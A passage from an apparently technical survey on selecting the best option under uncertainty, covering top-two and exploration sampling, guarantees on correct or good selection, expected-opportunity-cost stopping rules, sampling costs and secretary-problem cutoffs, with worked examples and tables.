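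The proof relies on runs of bad luck. If the best option fails every time, a policy with low cumulative regret samples it only about c·ln n times. With a true success rate of one half, the probability of that many failures in a row is (1/2)^(c·ln n) = n^(−0.69c), and the data then give no sign that the option is any good. An equal split keeps sampling every option, so the probability of a wrong choice falls exponentially. Doubling the number of samples then roughly squares a small error probability, turning 0.001 into 0.000001, whereas an error probability proportional to n⁻² falls only to a quarter of its value.

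This result is about large samples. Bubeck and colleagues also show that when n is small or moderate, a policy designed for low cumulative regret can make better final choices than an equal split, because it doesn't waste samples on clearly bad options.

### Top-two sampling

Russo's remedy is to make the policy sample the leader's strongest rival regularly. Each round has three steps:

1. Score every option under the current posterior. The option with the highest score is the leader, and the runner-up is the challenger.
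2. Sample the leader with probability β and the challenger otherwise. A common choice for β is one half.
3. Update the posterior and start again.

In top-two probability sampling, the score is the option's probability of being best. In top-two value sampling, it is

Vᵢ = E[highest utility of all options − highest utility of the options other than i].

The first rule scores each option by its probability of being best, and the second multiplies that probability by the option's average lead over the runner-up when it is best. The two rules therefore apply the same method to different goals, the first to the probability of correct selection and the second to expected utility.

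A third version, top-two Thompson sampling, chooses the pair at random. It draws from the posterior and takes the best option in that draw as the leader, then keeps drawing until a different option is best. That option becomes the challenger.

Suppose again that A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being best. Suppose also that A and B would each lead by 2 on average if they were best, while C would lead by 10. Their values are then 1.2, 0.6 and 1.0, so C replaces B as the challenger when options are scored by value. With β at one half, the options' chances of getting the next sample are as follows.

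| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Top-two probability sampling | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Top-two value sampling | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Top-two Thompson sampling | 46% | 39% | 15% |

In the last row, B's chance is the sum of three probabilities. B may be the leader and win the coin toss, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. It may also win the toss as the challenger to A, with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3/0.4 = 0.225, or as the challenger to C, with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.3/0.9 = 0.017.

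The two scores also disagree in the earlier example, in which S was certain to be worth 50, X was worth 51 or 49, and Y had a 10% chance of being worth 100. Top-two probability sampling chooses between S and X, which each have a 0.45 probability of being best. Top-two value sampling makes Y the leader, with a value of 4.95 against 0.45 for each of the others, although Y has the lowest expected utility. Neither score reflects how informative a sample would be, so either rule may waste samples on S, whose utility is already known.

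### The posterior error rate

Russo fixes the true utilities and studies Qₙ, the posterior probability after n samples that some option other than the truly best one is best. Under all three top-two rules, Qₙ shrinks roughly as exp(−Γ_β·n), with probability 1. The exponent Γ_β is the highest that any policy can achieve if it gives the best option a share β of the samples in the long run. If β has its ideal value, no policy can achieve a higher exponent, whatever share it uses. If β is one half, the exponent is at least half the ideal one, so the rule needs at most about twice as many samples in the long run. In Russo's fourteen test problems, the theoretical penalty for using one half was at most 34%.

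The rules reach these exponents without calculating ideal shares. If one rival has had more than its share of samples, the evidence against it is stronger than against the others, and its probability of being best becomes tiny compared with theirs. It then almost never becomes the challenger until the others have caught up.

Russo also proves that a rival's value and its probability of being best shrink at the same exponential rate, because the rival's average lead changes much more slowly. The same was true of EOC and the probability of a wrong choice in the previous section. Suppose two options differ by 1, the noise standard deviation is 1, the prior is flat and the sample means happen to equal the true utilities. After 50 samples of each, the worse option has a probability of being best of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a value of 1 × 10⁻⁸. After 200 samples of each, they are 8 × 10⁻²⁴ and 7 × 10⁻²⁶, so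 both have fallen by about 17 powers of ten. In this sense the two goals become equivalent as samples accumulate, but they can still lead to different sampling choices early on.

In simulations, top-two Thompson sampling with a fair coin did better than planners who knew the true utilities and followed the ideal long-run shares. To reach a posterior probability of 0.99, the planners needed at least 19% more samples in all fourteen problems, and two or three times as many in the worst cases. Russo suggests this is partly because fixed shares can't respond to the data. If the first few readings of an option are very poor, top-two sampling largely stops sampling it, while the planner keeps sampling it at the fixed rate.

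Russo left open whether a simple rule could replace the choice of β. Qin and You (2025), in *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration*, provide one. Their rule samples the leader with a probability equal to its share of the variance of the difference between the leader's and challenger's sample means. If both are equally noisy and the leader has had 100 samples and the challenger 25, the leader accounts for a fifth of the variance, so it gets the next sample with probability 0.2. For normal samples, they prove that top-two Thompson sampling with this rule is optimal in the long run, and they extend the approach to the probability of good selection.

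Even when the posterior error shrinks quickly, the probability of correct selection (PCS) over repeated runs may not rise quickly. *Rate-optimal Design for Anytime Best Arm Identification* (2025) tested two variants of top-two sampling with fixed budgets and found that their estimated error exponents kept falling as the budget grew, as expected for rules whose true exponent is zero. The likely cause is rare runs with misleading early data, which cause the same problem for the procedures in the previous section that track ideal shares. Russo's theorem is about individual runs and doesn't rule this out.

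### Exploration sampling

Kasy (2026), in *Experiments for policy choice*, distinguishes three aims that an experiment can have: to estimate effects precisely, to get good outcomes for the participants, or to pick a good policy afterwards. Kasy and Sautmann (2021), in *Adaptive Treatment Assignment in Experiments for Policy Choice*, designed exploration sampling for the third aim. They want the chosen programme to have the highest expected success rate, which is the expected-utility goal, but their sampling rule uses only the probabilities of being best. If option i has probability pᵢ of being best, its share of the next wave of participants is

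qᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the products are 0.24, 0.21 and 0.09, so the shares are 44%, 39% and 17%. These are close to the shares under top-two Thompson sampling with a fair coin. The formula gives the long-run shares under Thompson sampling with a redraw whenever the same option comes up twice in a row. No option can get more than half of a wave. If the probabilities were 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, Thompson sampling would give the two rivals 5% of the participants between them, while exploration sampling would give them 50%.

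Kasy and Sautmann used the rule in 2019 to help Precision Agriculture for Development, a non-profit organisation, enrol Indian rice farmers in a phone advice service. They tested six ways of making an automated call on 10,000 phone numbers, in 17 waves. A call counted as a success if the person answered all five questions.

| Time of call | Text message beforehand | Calls | Success rate | Probability of being best |
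|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 am | None | 903 | 16.1% | 0.009 |
| 10 am | 1 hour ahead | 3,931 | 19.3% | 0.754 |
| 10 am | 24 hours ahead | 2,234 | 17.9% | 0.073 |
| 6:30 pm | None | 366 | 14.5% | 0.011 |
| 6:30 pm | 1 hour ahead | 1,081 | 16.8% | 0.027 |
| 6:30 pm | 24 hours ahead | 1,485 | 18.0% | 0.126 |

The 10 am call with a text message an hour ahead is the best choice under both goals. It has about a 25% chance of being the wrong choice, but the expected loss is at most about 0.16 percentage points, or 16 completed calls in 10,000, based on the pairwise bound on EOC with the posteriors treated as normal. The evening call without a message had the lowest success rate, but its wider posterior made it slightly more likely to be best than the morning call without one.

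About 18.0% of the calls in the experiment succeeded, compared with an estimated 17.2% if the calls had been split equally among the methods. The field experiment had no comparison group that used another sampling rule, so it shows that exploration sampling is practical but not that it leads to better choices. Kasy and Sautmann used simulations to compare the rules. They treated success rates from three published experiments as the true rates and ran each rule 100,000 times. The table gives the results for ten waves, with losses in percentage points of the success rate.

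| Source of the success rates | Sampling rule | PCS | EOC | Average loss per participant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices for water disinfectant | Exploration | 98.9% | 0.08 | 7.0 |
| Prices for water disinfectant | Thompson | 98.2% | 0.13 | 4.2 |
| Prices for water disinfectant | Equal split | 93.3% | 0.51 | 17.8 |
| Incentives for seasonal migration | Exploration | 82.0% | 0.39 | 2.5 |
| Incentives for seasonal migration | Thompson | 80.1% | 0.43 | 2.1 |
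| Incentives for seasonal migration | Equal split | 74.9% | 0.54 | 12.0 |
| Prices for malaria treatment | Exploration | 59.2% | 0.60 | 3.1 |
| Prices for malaria treatment | Thompson | 58.9% | 0.61 | 2.8 |
| Prices for malaria treatment | Equal split | 52.9% | 0.85 | 7.4 |

Exploration sampling had the highest PCS and the lowest EOC in all three cases, while Thompson sampling was best for participants. With samples of about 1,000 to 2,200 people, Thompson sampling also made better final choices than an equal split, so its long-run weakness had not yet appeared. In the malaria case, exploration sampling chose the wrong option 41% of the time, but the average mistake lost only about 1.5 percentage points.

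### The correction to the optimality theorem

Kasy and Sautmann also published a three-part theorem, but *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification* (Ariu, Kato and colleagues, 2021) reports errors in all three parts. The theorem's three claims were that, as the number of waves grows, the best option's share of the samples approaches one half, the other shares settle at values that make the evidence against each other option equally strong, and EOC over repeated runs falls exponentially at the best rate possible for a policy that gives the best option half the samples.

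The first part was true, but its proof relied on theorems by Russo that don't cover success rates with beta priors. Ariu and colleagues supplied a valid proof. The second part gave the wrong limiting shares because Kasy and Sautmann used a formula for how likely the true utilities are to produce misleading data. The posterior depends instead on how well the actual data fit the hypothesis that another option is best, and a formula for that fit gives different shares for success-or-failure samples.

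The third part was false. Its proof assumed that if the shares settle down in nearly all runs, the average loss must fall at the matching rate. But if 1 run in √t still goes wrong after t samples, EOC may fall only as fast as 1/√t. Ariu and colleagues then used a 2016 result by Carpentier and Locatelli to show that no policy could achieve what the theorem stated. They describe k problems, each with k options, and show that every policy has an exponent of at most C/ln k times the theorem's exponent on at least one of them. They derive a value of 800 for C, so this bound is below the theorem's exponent only when there are more than about 10³⁴⁷ options. This refutes the theorem, which was stated for any number of options, but it leaves the claim unproved rather than refuted for lists of realistic length. The zero exponents reported for other top-two rules are a more practical reason to doubt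 the claim.

Ariu and colleagues replaced EOC in the theorem with the "posterior weighted policy regret",

W = Σ δᵢ · pᵢ,

where δᵢ is how far option i truly falls short of the best and pᵢ is its posterior probability of being best. They prove that under exploration sampling W falls exponentially, at the best rate possible for a policy that gives the best option half the samples. If A is truly best, B and C fall short by 1 and 5, and the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then W is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. That would be the expected loss of someone who chose at random using those probabilities. Someone who chose A would lose nothing. The corrected theorem therefore describes how fast beliefs improve, not how good the final choices are on average. Because the δᵢ are fixed, W also has the same exponent as Russo's posterior probability of a wrong answer. The correction does not affect the simulation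 results, which measured EOC directly.

### One policy for both purposes

In *Does 1/2-Tsallis-INF Also Work Well for Best-Arm Identification?*, Zhan, Han and Zhang (2026) examine how well a single policy can serve both the people in an experiment and those affected by the final choice. The policy they study keeps cumulative regret low whether the rewards are random or set by an adversary. They prove that if the decision-maker finally chooses the option with the lowest estimated total loss, the probability of a wrong choice after t samples can fall almost as fast as t⁻², but no faster. The settings that bring the policy closest to this rate also increase its cumulative regret, as the theorem of Bubeck and colleagues would suggest.

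Qin and Russo (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, let the decision-maker set the balance between the two purposes. In their model, people in a large population are treated one at a time, and the decision-maker can stop the experiment at any point and give everyone who remains the same option. The experiment and the rollout each have their own costs, which may include the utility lost through inferior treatments or a charge for every extra person in the experiment. They prove that for very large populations, these costs affect only the best option's share of the samples. The rest should always be divided so that evidence against every rival builds up at the same rate, which top-two Thompson sampling does automatically. The decision-maker therefore only has to adjust β. Setting it to 1 gives ordinary Thompson sampling, and lower values shorten the experiment.

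In Qin and Russo's simulation with six options and a population of 100 million, reducing β from nearly 1 made the experiment much shorter and hardly increased the total utility lost. They warn that their theory doesn't apply when the population is small, sampling is expensive or the options are almost equally good. In those cases, it may be better to stop early and accept an option that is not the best.

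## Deciding when to stop sampling

A decision-maker without a fixed budget needs a rule for when to stop sampling. Some rules stop once the probability of correct selection (PCS) reaches a set minimum, and others stop once the expected opportunity cost (EOC) falls to a set maximum. A third approach weighs the cost of further samples against the losses they would prevent.

### A guaranteed probability of correct selection

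In Bechhofer's method, the decision-maker chooses a probability, such as 95%, and a margin δ. The method guarantees that probability of selecting the best option only if the best option leads every other by at least δ. Problems with a smaller lead lie in the indifference zone.

For two options, the sample size follows from the normal distribution. Suppose each option gets n samples, with noise of known standard deviation σ. The difference between the sample means then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If the true gap is exactly δ, the better option has the higher sample mean with probability

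PCS = Φ(δ / (σ√(2/n))).

For this to be 0.95, δ must equal 1.645 standard errors, so

n = 2 · (1.645 · σ/δ)².

A larger gap makes the right choice more likely, so this sample size is enough for every gap of δ or more.

In the first section's example, two options were worth 60 and 59, the noise had a standard deviation of 10, and 50 samples of each gave a PCS of 0.69. Guaranteeing a PCS of 0.95 at a gap of 1 takes 542 samples of each. With more than two options, the hardest case is when every rival is exactly δ behind the best, and a larger constant replaces 1.645. For ten options the constant is about 2.42, which means about 1,170 samples of each.

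The earlier example of two options only 0.01 apart showed that a pure PCS target takes many samples to separate near ties, even though choosing the better option gains little. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap of 0.1 takes 100 times as many samples as a gap of 1, or about 54,000 of each option.

A Bayesian who samples until the posterior PCS reaches 95% has the same problem. Eckman and Henderson point out that exact ties also occur in practice. In a standard test problem about allocating storage space and machine speeds among the stations of a production line, several designs are equally good because of symmetry. A continuous posterior gives an exact tie zero probability, so the decision-maker keeps sampling to find out which design is best.

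### Accepting any good option

*Fixed-Confidence, Fixed-Tolerance Guarantees for Selection-of-the-Best Procedures* (Eckman and Henderson, 2018) argues that the indifference zone is a poor solution. A decision-maker can't check whether the best option leads by at least δ, and when there are many options it probably doesn't. δ may also differ from the margin the decision-maker would accept. Someone who would be happy with any option within 5 units of the best might set δ to 1 to make the guarantee more likely to apply, but this would take 25 times as many samples as setting it to 5.

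They recommend a guarantee on the probability of good selection (PGS) instead. Whatever the true utilities are, the procedure must choose an option within δ of the best with a probability of, say, 95%. The sample size can then depend on the margin alone, however small the true gaps are. One simple method they describe is for samples that always lie between 0 and 1. It takes

n = (2/δ²) · ln(2k/α)

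samples of each of k options and chooses the highest sample mean, where α is the acceptable probability of a bad choice. For ten treatments, a margin of 5 percentage points in the success rate and an α of 5%, this is about 4,800 patients per treatment. The number is high partly because the method has to work for any distribution of the samples.

Bechhofer's guarantee does not imply this one, even though having several good options might seem to make it easier to choose one of them. Eckman and Henderson show this with an odd procedure for three or more options. It chooses the option with the highest sample mean if that option is clearly ahead of the runner-up. If the top two are close, it picks at random from the others. When the best option leads by δ, the top two sample means are rarely close, and Bechhofer's guarantee holds. But when two excellent options are nearly tied and the rest are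 poor, the procedure usually picks a poor one.

For procedures that estimate each option independently and choose the highest estimate, Bechhofer's guarantee implies the PGS guarantee. The proof compares the real problem with an altered one, in which the best option and all the bad options stay the same but every other good option is lowered until it is exactly δ behind the best. Bechhofer's guarantee applies to the altered problem, so the best option has the highest estimate there with probability at least 0.95. The change does not affect the estimates of the best option or the bad options, so in the real problem the best option's estimate also beats those of all the bad options with probability at least 0.95. Whenever it does, the highest estimate belongs to a good option.

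This proof doesn't cover procedures that drop weak options before sampling ends, because the utility of one option then affects how much the others are sampled. Suppose a procedure keeps the two options with the highest sample means after a first round and then compares those two thoroughly. Improving the worst option can make the second-best more likely to be selected, because the worst option sometimes takes the best option's place in the second round. In 2018, Eckman and Henderson reported that the published PGS proofs for two sequential procedures were wrong, and that several other procedures had a proof of Bechhofer's guarantee but none for PGS.

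A PGS guarantee puts no limit on how bad the bad choices are. A limit on EOC does, and it also implies a PGS guarantee. This follows from the bound in the first section, which holds because every bad choice loses at least δ:

P(bad choice) ≤ EOC/δ.

With a margin δ of 2, an EOC of at most 0.1 guarantees that the probability of a bad choice is at most 5%. The EOC limit is usually much stricter than the PGS target it implies. As Eckman and Henderson explain, the two are equivalent only if the procedure always selects either the best option or one that is exactly δ worse. In practice, many bad choices lose more than δ, and choices that are good but not the best also add to the EOC.

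### A limit on the expected loss

An EOC limit can hold for every possible gap without an indifference zone. If two options are a distance d apart, and the difference between their sample means has a standard error of s, then

EOC = d · Φ(−d/s).

The EOC is small when the gap is tiny, because the decision-maker is wrong almost half the time but loses almost nothing. It is also small when the gap is large, because a mistake, though serious, almost never happens. The EOC is greatest, at 0.17 · s, when the gap is about 0.75 standard errors and the chance of error is 23%. A decision-maker can therefore limit the EOC for any gap by taking enough samples to make the standard error, s, small.

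With a noise standard deviation of 10, taking 578 samples of each option keeps the expected opportunity cost (EOC) below 0.1, whatever the gap between the options. Guaranteeing a 95% probability of correct selection (PCS) at a gap of 1 takes only slightly fewer samples, 542. Those 542 samples also keep the EOC below 0.104 for every gap, including gaps inside the indifference zone, where the PCS guarantee does not apply.

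In *Expected Opportunity Cost Guarantees and Indifference Zone Selection Procedures*, Chick (2003) introduced what was probably the first procedure to guarantee an EOC limit over repeated runs. The paper also shows that a well-known PCS procedure by Rinott implies such a limit. Chick's procedure estimates each option's noise variance from a first round of samples, then sets the option's total number of samples in proportion to that estimate. It divides the permitted EOC equally among the comparisons between the best option and each rival. With five options, ten first-round samples of each and an EOC limit of 0.4, each of the four comparisons may contribute 0.1. An option with an estimated standard deviation of 10 then gets 678 samples, compared with the 578 it would need if the standard deviation were known.

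A Bayesian can instead recalculate the leading option's posterior EOC after every sample and stop when it falls below a threshold. The table compares this rule with one that stops at a posterior PCS of 95%, for two options with a flat prior and a known noise standard deviation of 10.

| Samples of each option | Difference in sample means | Posterior PCS | Posterior EOC | Stop at a PCS of 95%? | Stop at an EOC of 0.05? |
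|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.040 | No | Yes |
| 10 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.066 | Yes | No |

In the first row, the options are so close that it hardly matters which one is better, but a decision-maker who wants a PCS of 95% will keep sampling for a long time. In the second row, the leader is probably better, but after so few samples it could still be much worse.

Checking the data after every sample can invalidate a frequentist guarantee. An experimenter who stops as soon as an ordinary significance test gives a positive result will find false differences far more often than the test's stated error rate. Eckman and Henderson explain that a Bayesian can check as often as they like, because the posterior depends on the data and not on the reason for stopping. If the true utilities come from the prior, at least 95% of the choices made at a posterior PCS of 95% or more will be correct.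 This is an average over all the problems the prior allows, but on a problem with two almost equal options, the same rule will choose the worse one nearly half the time. Eckman and Henderson add that statisticians disagree about whether inference should depend on the stopping rule.

### Branke, Chick and Schmidt's comparison

Branke and colleagues tested 19 procedures on thousands of combinations of problems and settings, mostly with 2 to 50 options. Eighteen of these paired one of six allocation rules with one of three stopping rules. The allocation rules were an equal split and five rules designed for PCS, PGS or EOC. The stopping rules ended sampling when a fixed budget ran out, when the posterior PGS reached a target, or when the posterior EOC fell to a target. The nineteenth procedure was KN++, an indifference-zone method that samples all surviving options equally and drops those that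 fall too far behind. In some problems they set the true utilities in a regular pattern, such as equal steps, and in others they drew the utilities at random. They usually ran each procedure 100,000 times per setting.

One set of random problems had five options, with a standard deviation of about 1 for both the true utilities and the noise. The table shows the average number of samples each procedure needed to reach an EOC of 0.01.

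| Allocation | Stopping rule | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | Fixed budget | 291 |
| OCBA for EOC | Fixed budget | 164 |
| OCBA for EOC | Posterior EOC | 94 |
| OCBA for EOC, using the true prior | Posterior EOC | 79 |

Better allocation reduced the number of samples by 44%, and switching to the EOC stopping rule reduced it by a further 43%. A fixed budget uses more samples than necessary when one option is clearly ahead and may run out when the options are close. A decision-maker who decides when to stop based on the results so far can use the samples saved on easy problems for harder ones.

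On the problems with a regular pattern, stopping on EOC generally took fewer samples than stopping on PCS, even to reach the same actual PCS. On the random problems, the best two options were sometimes almost equal, so Branke and colleagues used PGS with a margin instead of pure PCS targets. Stopping on PGS was the most efficient way to reduce the probability of a bad choice on these problems. With a suitable margin, it could also reach a given EOC with fewer samples than stopping on EOC, but the researchers found no way to predict which margin would produce the desired EOC. When utility is an economic value, they recommend using EOC both to allocate samples and to decide when to stop.

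KN++ often took far more samples than its target required. In random problems with 50 options, a margin of 0.1 and a target of at most 1% bad choices, it took 5,845 samples on average. OCBA for EOC with the PGS stopping rule took 803 and came much closer to the target error rate. KN++ takes extra samples because its guarantee has to cover the least favourable problem. In one problem with two options that differed by 0.5, KN++ with a margin of 0.3 and a target error rate of 2.5% chose wrongly only 0.1% of the time. It took 68 samples on average, twice as many as it needed for a 2.5% error rate.

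KN++ was the only procedure in the study with a proven guarantee on the probability of correct selection over repeated runs, and that guarantee holds only in the limit as the margin shrinks. It was slightly more efficient than the Bayesian procedures on random problems with several strong contenders, and its performance hardly depended on the size of the first round. The Bayesian procedures sometimes stopped too soon because a few early readings happened to be close together, which made the noise look smaller than it was. Branke and colleagues recommend at least six initial samples of each option.

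Their EOC stopping rule used the sum of pairwise losses, which overstates the true EOC, so the rule took more samples than necessary. Eckman and Henderson later tested exact calculation on problems with 100 options. When many options were nearly as good as the best, stopping on the exact EOC saved an average of 25% to 45% of the samples under OCBA and Thompson sampling. Calculating PGS exactly saved very few samples with these allocation rules.

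### Putting a price on samples

All these rules need a target, and the target should depend on what samples cost. Chick and colleagues ask whether a decision-maker should accept the same error rate when an observation costs $0.0001 as when it costs $100,000. They recommend choosing the procedure that minimises

expected sampling cost + EOC,

an approach they call the economics of selection. Both parts must be in the same unit. A company can use money, while a clinical trial could count the patients who get the worse treatment during the trial and those who get it afterwards. Chernoff took this approach in 1961, and Chick and colleagues report that he considered the early indifference-zone methods "rather primitive".

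In their main example, one option has a known utility of 0 and the other has an unknown utility θ. Each sample of θ costs 1 and has a noise standard deviation of 100,000. The prior for θ has a mean of 0 and is worth five samples, so its standard deviation is 100,000/√5, or about 44,700. Without any samples, the EOC is 17,841. After n samples it is

EOC = 17,841 · [1 − √(n/(n + 5))].

The table adds the probability of a wrong choice, which is arctan(√(5/n))/π under this prior.

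| Samples, and their cost | EOC | Total cost | Probability of a wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,841 | 17,841 | 50% |
| 10 | 3,274 | 3,284 | 19.6% |
| 50 | 830 | 880 | 9.7% |
| 207 | 212 | 419 | 4.9% |
| 400 | 110 | 510 | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 44 | 1,044 | 2.2% |
| 6,764 | 7 | 6,771 | 0.9% |

The best fixed sample size is 207. For a large sample size n, the expected opportunity cost (EOC) is roughly 44,600/n, so the total cost is lowest when the sampling cost and the EOC are about equal.

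This calculation gives a probability of correct selection (PCS) of about 95%, although that was not a target. The figure is an average over the prior, and the chance of error on a particular problem depends on the gap between the options. With 207 samples, the standard error is about 6,950.

| True gap | Chance of error | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49% | 49 |
| 2,000 | 39% | 774 |
| 5,225 | 23% | 1,181 |
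| 10,000 | 7.5% | 751 |
| 20,000 | 0.2% | 40 |

The expected loss peaks at a gap of 5,225, which is 0.75 standard errors. At a gap of 2,000, the decision-maker chooses wrongly 39% of the time. Guaranteeing a 95% probability of correct selection at that gap would take about 6,800 samples. The extra samples would cost about 6,600 but reduce the expected loss by only 674, from 774 to 100. Gaps smaller than 2,000 also have a prior probability of only 3.6%.

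Doubling the sample from 207 to about 416 halves the EOC but lowers the probability of a wrong choice only from 4.9% to 3.5%. Most remaining mistakes happen when the gap between the options is no more than a standard error or two. The probability of such a small gap and the average loss from a mistake are both proportional to the standard error, so the probability of a wrong choice shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the EOC in proportion to 1/n. Both would fall exponentially if the gap were fixed, but here they are averaged over a prior that includes gaps of every size.

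Someone whose goal is PCS can also use the economic approach if they can put a value on a correct choice. In the same example, if that value were 10,000 and the size of a mistake didn't matter, the best fixed sample size would be 230. If each sample cost an eighth as much, the best size would rise to about 930, whereas the size that minimises sampling cost plus EOC would rise from 207 to 594.

Deciding after each sample whether to continue has a much lower total cost than fixing the number of samples in advance. In the example, the best sequential rule has a total cost of about 195, compared with 419 for the best fixed sample size, and takes 119 samples on average. The decision-maker keeps sampling while the posterior mean of θ lies within a band around zero that narrows as samples accumulate. Sampling usually stops early when the options are far apart, so the number of samples varies widely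 between runs, with a standard deviation of 164.

The rule requires a higher probability of correct selection to stop early than to stop late, because early mistakes can be larger. After 20 samples, the posterior standard deviation is 20,000, so the rejected option could easily be better by many thousands. After 495 samples, the standard deviation is below 4,500.

### The case for fixed precision

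A defender of fixed precision can reply that the economic approach needs information many experimenters lack. Bechhofer's guarantee requires neither a prior nor an estimate of the loss from a wrong choice. A laboratory that compares wheat varieties may not know how many farmers will use its results or what a tonne of wheat will be worth to them. A drug regulator may want a standard that a company can't weaken by choosing a convenient prior.

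Chick and colleagues show that the economic approach can do without the prior. At its worst, the expected loss is 0.17 standard errors, so the decision-maker can choose n to minimise the highest possible total,

n · c + 0.17 · σ/√n,

where c is the cost of a sample. In the example, the answer is 416 samples. The total cost is then at most about 1,250 for any gap, compared with a maximum of about 1,390 for 207 samples. The price of this protection is a higher average cost under the original prior, about 522 instead of 419. The calculation still requires the decision-maker to measure mistakes in the same unit as samples.

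They also tested economic procedures for five options whose noise variances were unknown, with sampling costs from 1/16 to 64 per observation. No procedure had the lowest total cost in every setting. The indifference-zone procedures did badly when the sampling cost was high because they took the same number of samples at every cost. When the sampling cost was very low, the original KN procedure could have a lower total cost than a new sequential economic procedure, which stopped too early. The economic procedure stops when the estimated benefit of one more sample is less than its cost, so, like the one-step methods described earlier, it does not account for the value of many samples taken together.

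Fixed precision also involves a judgement about how much a mistake matters compared with a sample, even if the experimenter asks for 95% without making that comparison. In the example, taking enough samples for a PCS of 95% at a gap of 2,000 is worthwhile under the prior only if each sample reduces utility by less than about a thousandth of a unit. In the version without a prior, if the decision-maker rules out gaps below 2,000, that sample size is optimal when each sample reduces utility by about one fortieth of a unit.

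## Choosing when rejected options cannot be recalled

The stopping rules in the previous section let the decision-maker go back to any option once sampling ended. An employer often can't go back to a rejected applicant, because another firm may have hired them. The standard model of such choices is the secretary problem, which became widely known through a magazine puzzle in 1960.

A known number of options, n, arrive one at a time, and every order is equally likely. The decision-maker learns only how each new option ranks against those already seen, and must accept it or lose it for good. A decision-maker who rejects the first n − 1 options must take the last one. The rankings contain no measurement noise, so all the uncertainty is about the options that have not yet arrived.

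### Maximising the chance of getting the best

Only an option that is the best so far can be the best overall. If the option in position i of n is the best so far, it is the best overall with probability i/n, because that is the probability that the overall best is among the first i. This probability rises as the search goes on, while the chance of finding something better later falls. The best policy is therefore to pass over some number r of options, then take the first one that is better than all before it.

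*Secretary Problem Thresholds and Convergents of 1/e* (2026) gives a compact derivation of r. The best option is in position i with probability 1/n. If i is r or less, the decision-maker has already passed it over. If i is greater than r, the decision-maker gets it only by not stopping sooner, which requires the best of the first i − 1 options to be among the r that were passed over. That has probability r/(i − 1), so

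PCS = (r/n) · [1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1)].

Passing over one more option changes this by

(1/n) · [1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(n − 1) − 1],

so it is worth raising r until the sum of fractions is no more than 1. With 100 options, the sum is 1.003 when r is 36 and 0.976 when r is 37. The decision-maker should therefore pass over 37, and the probability of correct selection (PCS) is 0.371.

For large n, the formula becomes (r/n) · ln(n/r). Its maximum is 1/e, or about 37%, reached when r/n is also 1/e. *The Duration of Optimal Stopping Problems* (Demers, 2018) gives an intuitive reason for this cutoff. The search succeeds only if exactly one option after the cutoff sets a new record. If none does, the best option was among those passed over. If two or more do, the decision-maker takes the first and misses a better one. The expected number of new records after the cutoff is about ln(n/r), which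 equals 1 when r is n/e.

### Maximising the value of the chosen option

In *A new secretary problem with rank-based selection and cardinal payoffs*, Bearden (2006) changes the reward so that the decision-maker gains the value of the chosen option, whether or not it is the best. The options' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The decision-maker still learns only whether each option is the best so far, which is the only information the 37% rule uses.

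The best policy again has a cutoff. The search ends at position i, before the last option, with probability r/[i(i − 1)]. The chosen option is then the highest of i uniform values, which averages i/(i + 1). The search reaches the last option with probability r/(n − 1), and that option is worth ½ on average. The expected value is therefore

V = Σ r/[(i − 1)(i + 1)] + ½ · r/(n − 1),

where the sum runs from i = r + 1 to n − 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

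V = 1 − 1/[2(r + 1)] − r/(2n).

V is highest when (r + 1)² = n, so the decision-maker should pass over √n − 1 options. With 100 options, that is 9.

Bearden says he has no "dinner table explanation" of this result, but the two subtracted terms suggest one. The first is the loss from setting too low a standard. On average, the best of r uniform values falls short of 1 by 1/(r + 1), and the next option to beat it falls short by half as much. The second is the loss from waiting too long. With probability r/n, the best option is among the r options passed over, and the decision-maker must then take the last option, which is worth about ½ less than a good one. Raising r from 9 to 37 reduces the first loss from 0.050 to 0.013 but increases the second from 0.045 to 0.185.

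The table shows how different cutoffs perform with 100 options.

| Options passed over | PCS | Mean value | Chance of reaching the last option | Average number seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 22.1% | 0.905 | 9% | 31 |
| 20 | 32.6% | 0.876 | 20% | 53 |
| 37 | 37.1% | 0.802 | 37% | 74 |
| 50 | 34.9% | 0.740 | 51% | 85 |

The best of 100 uniform values averages 0.990, so the expected opportunity cost is 0.085 when the decision-maker passes over 9 options and 0.188 when the decision-maker passes over 37. When the search ends before the last option, the longer search gives a mean value of 0.982, compared with 0.945 for the shorter one. But the longer search reaches the last option four times as often. It is also less likely to meet the looser standard of selecting a value above 0.9, which it does in 66% of searches, compared with 77% for the shorter search.

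Here the two goals conflict more as options are added, whereas in earlier sections they usually conflicted less as samples accumulated. With a million options, the 37% rule still selects the best one 37% of the time, but the mean value of the selected option is only 0.816. Passing over only the first 999 options raises the mean value to 0.999 but lowers the chance of selecting the best to 0.7%.

### How the cutoff depends on the values

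The square-root cutoff comes from assuming that values are uniformly distributed. In *Secretary Problem with quality-based payoff* (2016), Blanc, Borthagaray and colleagues keep Bearden's rules but allow other distributions. They prove that, for any distribution, the cutoff that maximises expected value is not much above n/e. The next table gives approximate cutoffs for 10,000 options. The figure for normally distributed values is a rough calculation from the expected maximum of a normal sample.

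| Distribution of values | Options passed over, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 99 |
| Normal | 700 |
| Exponential | 1,020 |
| Pareto, where the chance of exceeding x is x^(−1.5) | 2,960 |
| One option worth 1 and the rest worth 0 | 3,680 |

The cutoff rises as the gap between the best options and the others grows, because a decision-maker who settles too soon then loses more. The last row is the original secretary problem, where the two goals are the same. The cutoff has no useful lower limit, since the decision-maker needs to pass over only one option if almost all of them are excellent.

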